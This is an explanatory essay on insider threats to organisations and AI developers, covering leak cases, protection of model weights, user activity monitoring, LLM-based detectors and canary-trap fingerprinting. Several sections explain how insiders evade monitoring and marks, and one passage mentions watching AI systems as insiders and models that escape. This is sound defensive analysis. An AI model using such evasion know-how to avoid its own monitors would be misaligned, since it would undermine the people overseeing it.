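Adding people reduces the risk of theft only if a theft would require all of them to take part. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile and any of ten guards can open a store alone, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 1 in 100. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Adding an approver can also leave more requests unchecked if each approver assumes that the other will check. If one approver working alone skips 30% of requests, but two approvers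 each independently skip 60%, the share that nobody checks rises from 30% to 36%.

Clark and Wilson suggested randomly choosing the people who carry out a task together, so that two conspirators would be paired only by chance. An organisation can also test its approvers by planting bad requests and counting how many they let through, but the test works only if the approvers don't know when to expect them. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards were rated "outstanding", and their scores contributed to $2.2 million in bonuses.

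### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Three large American leaks show which limits were missing. Chelsea Manning was an army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad in 2009 and 2010. After the September 2001 attacks, critics blamed agencies for hoarding information, and the State Department put its diplomatic cables on the military's secret-level network, so an analyst who worked on Iraqi militias could read a cable from Reykjavik. Manning copied more than 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of war reports. She carried much of the material out on rewritable discs, from an office where people often brought in music. She needed no one's approval to read widely or to write files to a disc.

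The Pentagon then disabled the ability to write to removable media on most of its secret-level computers. Officials told the Senate in March 2011 that about 12% kept it for operational reasons. The Pentagon also required two people to handle any transfer from a classified system to an unclassified one, and the State Department took its cable database off the network. People still dispute how much harm the leak did. Officials warned that it put lives at risk, but at Manning's sentencing in 2013 the general who had led the Pentagon's review could not name anyone killed because of it.

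Removing disc drives does little to limit the people who run the computers. Edward Snowden worked for NSA contractors in Hawaii, for much of that time as a system administrator. His job included moving large numbers of files between systems, and he could do it alone. In a 2016 review, the House Intelligence Committee said he took about 1.5 million documents. Snowden disputes that number, and Barton Gellman, one of the journalists he gave documents to, called the review "aggressively dishonest". According to a 2014 NSA memo, a civilian colleague typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied tricking co-workers out of their passwords.

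The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, promised a two-person rule for system administrators and planned to automate enough of their work to do without 90% of them. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully applied two-person controls at its data centres. Nor had it meaningfully reduced the number of users with privileged access, meaning rights that ordinary users lack to change systems, permissions or records. The agency could not document how many such users it had started with, and least privilege is hard to enforce without a list of which users hold which rights.

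Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He had a Top Secret clearance because the networks carried Top Secret material, and he used it to read reports on the war in Ukraine. In 2022 he began posting what he read to an online chat group, first by typing it out and later by photographing printouts. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that he had acted alone. Night crews worked without supervision, nobody controlled what people printed, and leaders had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the unit's mission.

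Supervisors had also caught Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access. The inspector general stressed that some members of the unit deliberately held back details because they feared security officials would overreact, and that a full report could have ended the leak months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The Pentagon ordered tighter control of Top Secret documents and better ways of detecting electronic devices in secure rooms. A prompt report would only have shortened the leak, but a rule that let Teixeira repair the network without searching its contents might have prevented most of it.

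### What the limits cost

Manning's case shows what can happen when agencies share too much information, but sharing too little is also dangerous, as an attack during the same months showed. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had already found his emails to a suspected terrorist, reportedly the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. The Washington task force was responsible for the case, but each office thought the other was watching for further messages. The Washington office looked only at Hasan's formal evaluations, which were all positive. The army kept more detailed files on officers locally and destroyed them when an officer moved. An official concluded that the emails were research and never told Hasan's superiors about them.

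Bunn and Sagan blame restricted information sharing for only part of this. Colleagues had heard Hasan defend suicide bombing for years. But disciplining him would have taken a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to transfer to another base, which would then have to deal with him. Wider access to files would not have changed those incentives.

Compartmentation can also leave too few people to challenge a mistake. Only five people at CIA headquarters knew about the false source GTPROLOGUE, and for nearly three years they could not agree on whether he was genuine. A central office that sees everything could address this problem, but it would be an attractive place for a hostile insider to work. Robert Hanssen, the FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. A better compromise is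 to share warnings about people across compartments while keeping other secrets within them. A small team could have learned of Hasan's emails and his colleagues' complaints without reading anything else that either office held.

Access also accumulates when people change jobs and keep their old permissions, and taking it away can do damage. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that withdrawing a permission from someone who is using a file may badly disrupt the work, but letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive. Permissions that expire unless somebody renews them avoid much of this, because forgotten permissions lapse on their own. However, people will sometimes be locked out of something they need.

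People also stop obeying limits that get in their way. On a visit to a Russian nuclear institute, Bunn saw two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, in the corridor leading to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff turned it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Any insider planning a theft would have known to choose a Thursday. At Y-12 in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences to a building full of weapons-grade uranium. A new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards had tired of checking them.

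Bunn and Sagan recommend dropping rules that achieve little. They quote one specialist's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. That number is a guess, but the advice is good, because people who learn to ignore a silly rule will find it easier to ignore the next one. More broadly, they advise against ever depending on a single barrier. In one study, researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without leaving signs that the usual inspections would find.

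### Guarding model weights from staff

AI developers now face the same problem as the hospital, but with model weights, which are far more valuable than patient records. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers have other secrets to protect as well. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (March 2024) reported the indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI technology and sharing it with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief can put stolen AI code to use quickly, unlike stolen chip designs, which require the means to build the chips.

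In 2024, the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for protecting AI model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 organised cybercrime and insiders, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls for SL3, which RAND says companies could introduce in stages over six to 12 months.

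ASL-3, the third level of Anthropic's own scale, is meant to provide less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party control that closely follows the principles above. An employee who needs the weights proves their identity with a physical security key and gives a written or stated reason. A second person must approve at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically. Anthropic had already said in a 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, that it was introducing two-party controls.

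As a second measure, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Because the weights are large, a low limit makes them slow to steal. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and only one megabyte could leave each second, copying them out would take nearly 12 days, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic described the first version of these limits as preliminary and said they were not yet as low as it wanted.

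The standard in Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has revised repeatedly, leaves out the insiders with the best opportunity. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that day, about a week before the launch of Claude Opus 4, the company changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy counts insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard does cover "basic" insiders, who have no lasting access and cannot request temporary access.

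Anthropic still applies two-party control to the employees it excluded, so the change weakened its commitment but not necessarily its practice. Admitting a gap is also more useful than claiming protection that doesn't exist. But the company's reasoning about other attackers makes the exclusion hard to justify. Anthropic left out states that specifically target it because it expected the model to add little to their ability to do harm. An engineer who steals the weights for money could sell them to a group whose ability to do harm would increase a lot.

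Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a LessWrong essay, argues that corporate espionage teams at the cloud companies hosting the weights could probably access them, though Anthropic's policy includes such teams among the attackers it should stop. People at Anthropic dispute this. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't inspect Anthropic's arrangements with those companies.

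By October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aimed to harden its internal systems broadly by July 2027. It also wanted to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". The company had built prototypes of isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its work, but had put little effort into the accompanying physical security. In May, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

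On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has not been convicted. According to a court filing cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Excess access used to be less dangerous because few people knew where to look, but a tool that searches everything an employee can open removes that protection. The same concern applies to the permissions companies give AI agents.

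Five people familiar with OpenAI told NDTV that anyone who could see its code could also see the technical details of many projects. One of them said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, and ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes an earlier statement that lists insider-risk programmes among the company's defences. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

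*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's SL3. That rating looks generous. According to the same commentary, unauthorised users reportedly used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The accounts of OpenAI also indicate that the company had not yet applied least privilege to its own research.

A company that reached SL3 would still be protected only against theft of the weights. Researchers often test versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could use such a model to mount a large cyberattack. Limiting outgoing data would not help, because the employee would not need to copy anything. The company would have to restrict who may run these versions and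 require a second person to read and approve requests for the most dangerous uses.

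## Monitoring what insiders do on computer systems

Even when access is limited, employees still have whatever access their jobs require, and some will misuse it. User activity monitoring is meant to detect this misuse. Software records what people do on an organisation's computers, looks for behaviour that is unusual for the person or the job, and passes the oddest cases to an analyst. US agencies have had to monitor their classified networks since 2012, and many companies also monitor their own networks. The approach grew out of James P. Anderson's 1980 report.

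### From log entry to alert

Monitoring starts with a log of logins, emails sent, files opened or copied, websites visited and USB drives plugged in. Large companies produce millions of log entries a day, according to *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study that used AI agents to simulate whole offices. Software therefore often condenses the entries into one row of numbers per user per day, including how many files the user opened and how many emails they sent outside the company.

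Some systems also log the service that checks a user's identity before opening other applications. According to *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), these logs can reveal suspicious logins. Someone who logs in at six in the morning normally goes on to read a message or open a document, so a login with no activity after it is suspicious. Software will find it only if it checks for missing activity.

The next step is a baseline, a description of what is normal. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), a short guide from an American intelligence association, suggests building one from login habits, file access and communications. The software then scores each new day by its distance from the baseline. A simple score is

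$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where x is today's count, μ is the average of past counts, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies.

Suppose an accountant opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and one day she opens 120. Measured against her own average, she scores (120 − 40)/10 = 8. If daily counts followed a bell curve, an ordinary employee would score above 3.1 on about one day in a thousand, so 8 looks alarming. But it is the end of the financial year, and her colleagues in accounts averaged 110 files each that day, with a standard deviation of 20. Measured against them, she scores only 0.5. If they had averaged 45 files with a standard deviation of 15, she would have scored 5 and the software would have sent an alert.

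Real activity counts include more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so an organisation has to set the threshold by checking how many alerts it would have produced in the past. Real systems also combine many scores, because a busy day matters more if the person then plugs in an unfamiliar drive.

Finally, somebody looks at the alert and tries to explain it. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system used at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The system closes most low-risk cases automatically. In serious cases, it can cut off an employee's access to the internal network before a person has looked at the case. It sends the remaining cases to a security engineer or, if a skilled attacker seems to be involved, to a senior expert. Most alerts have ordinary explanations. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) lists nightly backups, new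 software and engineers dealing with an outage among the harmless activities that resemble attacks.

### Ten false alerts a day

Monitoring software can produce mostly false alerts even when its false-alarm rate is low, because it checks every user every day. A rate of 0.1% per user per day is one-fiftieth of the rate for the 5% test in the first section, which ran only once. With 10,000 users, software with this rate still produces 10 false alerts a day, or about 2,500 in a working year of 250 days. If the organisation has ten hostile insiders and each sets off one alert during the year, only one alert in 251 is real.

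If the false alarms fell at random, about 22% of loyal employees would set off at least one in a year:

$$1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 0.22$$

In practice they probably fall repeatedly on the same people with irregular hours or unusual jobs, which is easier for the analysts but unpleasant for those employees.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* treats analysts' attention as the scarce resource and judges every detector by how many attacks it finds while raising no more than ten false alerts a day. One analyst could deal with ten alerts a day at half an hour each, but it is hard to stay alert for the one that matters after hundreds that did not. The guards at Y-12 had the same difficulty with their fence alarms.

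The same study tested having a language model read the alerts first. The model was good at removing false alarms but also discarded a third of the real attacks it saw. Cover stories could also influence it, which is worrying because insiders know what excuses are believable in their office. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends using fixed rules to combine the signals about each identity and using a language model only at the end, with strict limits on what it may decide.

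### The CERT dataset

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need logs in which they know who was hostile. Companies rarely release their logs, for privacy reasons, and cannot be sure which of their employees are hostile. Most researchers therefore use artificial data from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

Joshua Glasser and Brian Lindauer described in 2013 how they made synthetic data for testing insider threat detectors. A program simulated a company, with an organisation chart, friendships, and computers assigned to people, and generated months of logins, emails, file activity, web visits and use of USB drives. The designers then wrote stories about hostile insiders and inserted the matching events. In one story, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company.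 The detectors look for this kind of departure from an employee's usual behaviour.

The most popular version, r4.2, covers 1,000 simulated employees over 17 months. Seventy are hostile, which is far more than most employers should expect but gives researchers enough cases to count. Those seventy account for about 7,300 of some 32 million log entries. A later version, r6.2, has five hostile employees among 4,000. Version r4.2 was still in use in November 2026, when *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) tested detectors on it.

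Published scores on r4.2 are often excellent. The table compares RedChronos, *DMFI* (2025) and *Insight-LLM* (2025), three detectors from 2025 that use language models. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile items that are flagged. The last two columns are calculations from the published figures.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Hostile share of test data | Precision if 1 in 1,000 were hostile |
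|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedChronos | 93% | 99% | 2.2% | about 24% | 4% |
| DMFI | 95% | 93% | 0.9% | about 16% | 9% |
| Insight-LLM | 96% | 97% | 4.8% | about 56% | 2% |

A detector's precision depends on how much of the test data is hostile, and that share can be calculated from its precision, recall and false-positive rate. RedChronos flagged 98.7% of hostile items and 2.2% of harmless ones, so a hostile item was about 45 times more likely to be flagged. Its precision of 93% means it flagged about 14 hostile items for every harmless one, so the test data must have contained about 14 hostile items for every 45 harmless ones. Li and colleagues, like earlier researchers, kept fewer than 20,000 harmless samples because harmless activity so heavily outnumbered hostile activity in the real data. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors but gives little indication of how one would perform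 in an office. At one judgement per user per day, these false-positive rates would give an organisation of 10,000 people between 90 and 480 false alerts daily.

Insight-LLM's figures need extra caution because its combined score, a kind of average of precision and recall, is higher than both. RedChronos had another advantage because Li and colleagues improved its instructions by trying them out on 4,000 log entries from r4.2, which they also used for the test.

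*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) gives more useful results because it also reports them per person. Its detector had a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 81.4% on r4.2, which corresponds to finding 57 of the 70 hostile employees and wrongly flagging 42 others. It also cut false alerts from about 80 a day to about 6 for 1,000 users, so an organisation with 10,000 users could expect about 63 a day. The CERT data are simulated, but the study describes them as real company data and presents the result as evidence that its method works outside a simulation.

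Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether detectors trained on CERT data also work on data from other organisations. On CERT data, their four detectors had a precision of 88% to 96% and a recall of 93% to 96%. They then tested the same detectors on logs from three other simulated organisations: a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution. Three of the four flagged everything, so their recall was 100% but their precision was only 30%. The fourth did little better, with a precision of about 35% and a recall of 71% to 75%.

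The detectors had presumably learned patterns specific to CERT's generator instead of anything general about insiders. Yu and colleagues also asked five security experts to rate how realistic the log entries were, from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, against 4.20 for their own data and 4.25 for logs from a competition between student teams. The CERT email they reproduce reads like programme notes for the ballet *Sylvia*. Yu and colleagues had an interest in making CERT look bad, and their own simulated organisations had only 20 employees each. Still, there is little reason to trust a detector in a real company if it fails this completely on new simulated data.

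Xiaohongshu has deployed RedChronos on its own logs, and Li and colleagues estimate that it reduces the number of log samples people have to examine by about 90%. They do not report precision or recall for those logs. The system could still discard evidence of a real threat, and the company cannot easily tell whether it has without knowing which insiders were hostile.

### A stolen account in a simulated office

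Language models can read messages and logs together, which should help with the human review. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on 381 ordinary log entries and four from an insider. Both models found all four insider entries, but Claude also flagged about 10% of the ordinary ones, giving a precision of 9.4%, and GPT-4o flagged 44.5%, giving a precision of 2.3%.

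Flynt's test from March 2026 used ten newer models and a harder problem. A program simulated 51 days at a company and kept a record of what happened, so that the messages, logs and correct answers could not contradict each other. The logs held 2,904 records, of which 106 came from three problem employees. Jordan carelessly left a password in some code, Tasha was resentful and looked at other departments' files, and Jax stole data and kept his messages deliberately bland.

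Each model first looked for unusual employees in a period before Tasha, Jax or Jordan had done anything wrong. It then read the logs a week at a time and picked out anyone who showed at least two warning signs. It retrieved those people's full histories and gave a verdict on each. All ten models caught both Tasha and Jax. The main results left out Jordan because his one leaked password counted as only one warning sign. Flynt therefore ran a parallel search for leaked passwords.

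Only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, avoided accusing Chris, who was innocent. A colleague, Jax, had phoned Chris and tricked him into giving up access to his account. Seventeen minutes later, somebody logged in as Chris from an unfamiliar computer at a home address, while Chris kept working on his usual device at the office. The two sessions could not both have been his, which should have shown that he was a victim, and the two successful models reasoned this way. The other eight identified the phone call and connected it to the login, but treated the login as evidence against Chris. They accused three people, two of them correctly, for a precision of 67%.

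There were so few people to catch that one mistake makes the difference between 67% and 100%, so the percentages are not precise estimates. The kind of mistake is more informative, because an investigator who confuses an account with its owner will interrogate the person Jax robbed. A model can also reach a good final verdict through a useless process. Llama 3.3, one of the eight models, flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees in the clean period at the start. Flynt calls a model that examines nearly everybody "a review system" rather than a detection system.

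### Theft at five files a day

The accountant who opens 40 files a day could open and sell five extra files every day. Her daily score would be 0.5, the same as on many innocent days, but by the end of the year she would have sold 1,250 files. A thief who took the same number in one evening would score more than 120.

She could also take more files if she increased the number slowly, because many systems keep updating the baseline to follow changes in people's work. If she opened 1% more files each working day, she would double her reading in about 70 working days while never being more than about 16% above her average for the previous 30. If she was already spying when the software first set her baseline, there would be no change to detect.

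Looking at longer periods helps if normal workloads stay steady. If her daily counts varied independently around 40, her yearly total would have a standard deviation of only about 158, and an excess of 1,250 files would be almost 8 standard deviations above the mean. But ordinary workloads change by more than an eighth in a year, when someone gains a client or a colleague goes on leave, so a yearly test sensitive enough to catch her would also flag much of the accounts department.

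Flynt's simulation has a smaller version of this problem. Jax copied files one night, compressed them the next and moved them to cloud storage the night after. If software reads logs in separate weekly batches, these steps may be split between two batches, with too little in either to raise an alert. This is easier to fix than the accountant's case, because the three steps are distinctive when viewed together, and all ten models connected them when given Jax's full history.

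A spy who takes only material provided for the job leaves no trail of unusual access. A log of what Ames or Walter Kendall Myers read would have shown mostly documents that their jobs required. Decoy files avoid part of this problem because nobody has a good reason to open them even once.

### Nathan Laatsch

People who run the monitoring have a further advantage because they know what it is meant to detect. Nathan Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, in 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance. He was an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division. *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reports that his work involved monitoring the agency's systems for the kind of conduct he later admitted. According to an FBI affidavit quoted by Law & Crime, he also helped law enforcement with "insider threat tools".

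Early in 2025 Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government, saying he did not share the Trump administration's values and offering classified documents. The US government has not named the country, though ClearanceJobs cites a Washington Post report that it was Germany. To prove who he was, he attached photographs of two government identity cards with his name and face blacked out. The recipient told the Americans, and the FBI opened its investigation in March. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports from court records that other details left visible on one of the cards were enough to identify him.

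An undercover FBI agent then wrote to him as a representative of the foreign government. Over three days at the end of April, Laatsch copied documents by hand at his classified workstation. He took the notes out in his socks and in the bottom of his lunch box, typed them up and put them on a thumb drive, which he left in a park in Arlington, Virginia, on 1 May. The drive held nine documents, eight of them Top Secret, according to SC Media's *Former DIA IT specialist pleads guilty to attempting to leak classified information*. A week later he asked for citizenship in return for more.

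On 10 May he assured his contact that colleagues would struggle to investigate him secretly. To hide a case from him, they would have to change his permissions, and he said "I'd notice". He added that he knew the stupid mistakes other people made and could avoid them. Later that month he copied more notes, and on 29 May he used a laptop at a picnic table to transfer over 20 more documents. The FBI arrested him that day.

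Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information. The maximum penalty is life in prison, but the plea agreement recommends between 11 and 18 years, and a judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027. The FBI controlled both deliveries, so no foreign government received the documents.

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the DIA's monitoring raised an alert before the tip arrived. Reading nine documents in three days would hardly stand out in a count of files opened, and handwritten notes don't appear in a log. He was caught because he wrote to a country that reported him. ClearanceJobs compares him with Jonathan Toebbe, who offered American naval nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020 and was proud of having escaped detection at work. Brazil reported him too. If either man had approached a hostile service, it would have had good reason to keep quiet,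 and his case might never have become public. Known cases are therefore little help in estimating how many such people monitoring misses.

Robert Hanssen's searches of the FBI's own case files show that the weakness Laatsch described is an old one. An agency can reduce it by having a separate team monitor the monitoring staff on a system they cannot see, as the 1980 report's idea of keeping several independent records already suggested. It can also change the staff's permissions at random intervals, so that a change no longer warns anyone of an investigation. But someone must monitor the second team too, and with each extra team, more people know how the monitoring works.

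### The case for monitoring anyway

Monitoring affects what insiders can steal, even when it does not catch them. Laatsch, who knew the agency's monitoring from the inside, copied documents with pen and paper and evidently thought it unwise to copy them electronically. Restrictions on removable drives were probably part of the reason too, though the public record doesn't establish exactly why he copied by hand. He told his contact that many of the documents had taken him 40 to 60 minutes each. At 50 minutes each, the 250,000 cables that Manning copied would have taken about a century of full-time work. An insider who copies this slowly can still do great harm by choosing documents well, since one page may name a source.

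Most insiders are less careful than Laatsch. An employee who downloads a customer list on her last afternoon, or posts a password where anyone can read it, has usually not thought about baselines. Simple rules can catch both without subtle scoring. Verizon's figures suggest that most insiders involved in breaches at ordinary companies made a mistake, so alerts from these rules may be much of what a company gets for its money. INSA advises treating the software's output as an aid to decisions, and responding differently to an angry employee than to one who was deceived.

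Any deterrent effect that monitoring has on theft is as hard to measure as the polygraph's. It presumably depends on employees believing that somebody reads the logs. Watching everyone closely also loses some goodwill, which matters if an organisation relies on colleagues to report what software misses.

Logs and cameras are much more useful once there is a suspect. Video from inside the DIA showed Laatsch writing at his desk, tearing off pages, folding them and pushing them into his socks. According to ClearanceJobs, it is unclear whether the camera was already there or whether investigators installed it to watch him. Either way, investigators had a name and a few dates, so they had time to look into every odd thing he did instead of searching for one person among thousands.

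## Marked documents and decoys that identify a leaker

Investigators already had Laatsch's name when they filmed him. More often, an organisation knows only that something has leaked and who could have leaked it. It can then give the suspects marked or decoy information instead of searching everyone's logs for odd behaviour. If that information later appears elsewhere, or someone merely uses it, it will point to one of them.

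### Barium meals and canary traps

A barium meal is information that a counterintelligence officer feeds to a suspect and then looks for on the other side. The name comes from the barium that patients swallow because it shows up on an X-ray. The East Germans who asked "Jack" about three names were doing this with a single suspect. When there are several suspects, each gets a different version, and the version that leaks shows whose copy it came from. Tom Clancy called this a canary trap in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, though intelligence services had used the method for years.

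Copies can differ physically. Code and Dagger, a website about espionage, quotes Joe Navarro, formerly of the FBI, describing documents with a scratch, a tiny tear or a misspelled word deep in the text. Scratches and tears help identify a copy only if somebody recovers the paper or a good picture of it.

In 2010 the National Basketball Association tried to find out who was leaking its memos by changing a few numbers or words in the copies for different teams, according to Fox News' *Sessions announces steps to crack down on leakers*. When one version reached the press, the league traced it to Joe Dumars, a Detroit Pistons official, and fined him $500,000. If the copies differed only by team, the league must have had another reason to single out Dumars from his colleagues.

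A Canadian case has a fuller public record. Political parties in Alberta can get the provincial voter list, and Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains that the agency marks each copy so that it can tell who received it. In April 2026 an anonymous tip led the agency to an online database of nearly three million names and addresses, run by a separatist group called the Centurion Project. According to Global News, the agency's lawyer told a court that the marks were invented voters and that those in the database matched a copy the agency had given to the Republican Party of Alberta in 2025. A judge ordered the database offline three days after the tip.

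The invented voters showed which copy of the list had leaked, but not who leaked it. The lawyer said he did not know whether someone in the Republican Party of Alberta had handed the list over or someone had picked it up from a desk. The party denies wrongdoing and said its contractors had also had access, according to Western Standard's *Republican Party of Alberta gave third-party individuals access to electoral data*.

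The marks did not stop the list from spreading either. The agency wrote to 566 people who had used the database, and 21 people had full copies, according to Global News' *Scope of how many people accessed leaked voter list may be incomplete* (2026). Investigations were continuing in late November, when the provincial government proposed raising the maximum fine from $100,000 to $1 million, as Global News' *Alberta proposes new limits, penalties for provincial voter list after privacy breach* (2026) reported. The agency now also looks for its invented voters among the signatures on petitions, according to Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), presumably because a signature in an invented name suggests that somebody copied names from the list.

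### Ten places, two wordings

Suppose a company is sending a confidential report to 1,000 people. The writer picks ten places where two wordings would do equally well, such as "large" and "big", and gives each recipient a different combination. There are

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

combinations, which is enough for everybody. A recipient who posts the whole report online identifies his own copy.

A leaker is harder to identify when a reporter quotes only part of a marked document. Each mark in the quoted text halves the list of suspects, so if 1,000 people received the document, four marks leave about 62 suspects and seven leave about eight. In Tom Clancy's novel Patriot Games, Jack Ryan writes lurid summary paragraphs to tempt reporters into quoting them.

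If the reporter paraphrases, all ten marks disappear. Differences of substance, such as a date or a sum of money, can survive a paraphrase, but they require giving most recipients false information, and loyal recipients may act on it. The basketball league took this risk when it changed numbers. Alberta's invented voters are a better choice because an honest party would at most waste a letter on one.

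Using nearly every combination is also dangerous. If a newspaper's editor changes "big" to "large" in one marked place, there is a 98% chance that the new combination belongs to an innocent recipient. Using 20 marked places would give more than a million combinations for the same 1,000 people, and reduce the chance that one stray change would match somebody else's copy to about 1 in 1,000.

Two leakers who compare copies can also change the marks on purpose. With ten marks, their copies differ in about five places, and they can see where. By choosing either wording at each of these places, they can make 32 versions. Two are their own, and nearly all the other 30 belong to innocent colleagues. They can't see the five marks on which their copies agree, so those marks stay in the leaked version and narrow the search to about 32 people. But an investigator who doesn't suspect collusion will accuse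 the wrong person.

### Codes that resist collusion

Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, showed how to choose the combinations of wordings so that comparing copies helps leakers much less. According to *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010), they also found that when each place has only two wordings, no code can guarantee catching at least one member of a group of colluders with no risk of framing someone else. They therefore accepted a small risk, which the sender can set in advance.

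Their codes assume that colluders won't change the wording where all their copies agree, which cryptographers call the marking assumption. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example for four recipients, with 0 and 1 standing for the two wordings.

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Ben | 000 | 111 | 111 |
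| Carl | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| Dora | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The sender scatters the nine places through the document in a secret order. Suppose Ann and Carl compare copies. They find six differences, which are the places in blocks 1 and 2, but they can't tell which block each place belongs to. To frame Ben, they would have to put 0 at all three places in block 1 and 1 at all three in block 2. If they choose three of the six places at random for the 1s, they succeed one time in 20. Otherwise at least one 1 ends up in block 1, which identifies Ann because only her copy has 1s there.

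Longer blocks make the same guess much less likely to work. With ten places in each block, it would frame Ben once in 184,756 attempts. In larger groups, the investigator looks for a sharp change between two neighbouring blocks. Only one recipient's copy changes at that point, so colluders without that copy can find the boundary only by chance.

This protection takes a lot of marks. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) traces how mathematicians reduced the number. In Boneh and Shaw's construction for large audiences, it grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square and proved that no code could do better by more than a constant factor. *The Blob* (2020) gives a formula for the number of marks that is enough with a refined version of Tardos's method:

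$$L \approx \frac{\pi^2}{2}\, c^2 \ln\frac{U}{P}$$

Here c is the number of colluders, U the number of recipients and P the acceptable chance of a false accusation. With 1,000 recipients and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false accusation, a document needs about 270 marks for two colluders, 1,700 for five and 6,800 for ten.

For most office documents, a canary trap works against one careless leaker but not against two who cooperate. Tracing a leak by two colluders takes 270 changes, and a two-page memo of perhaps 1,000 words can't hold that many and still read naturally. A film or a large database can hold thousands. If the colluders can blank out half the marks they cannot see, the number required quadruples to about 1,090. No number of wording changes is enough against a complete paraphrase.

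### Decoy files, passwords and records

A marked document is useful only after it leaks, but a decoy can raise an alarm while the insider is still looking around, because nobody has a legitimate reason to access it.

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) describes software that generated believable documents and placed them among real ones. Some contained false passwords that set off an alert when anyone tried to use them. Others contained a hidden beacon that contacted a server when somebody opened the file and reported when and where. The researchers tested the documents on computers they had left for attackers to break into. The test showed that the alarms could work, but not how often a disloyal employee would open a decoy or try its passwords.

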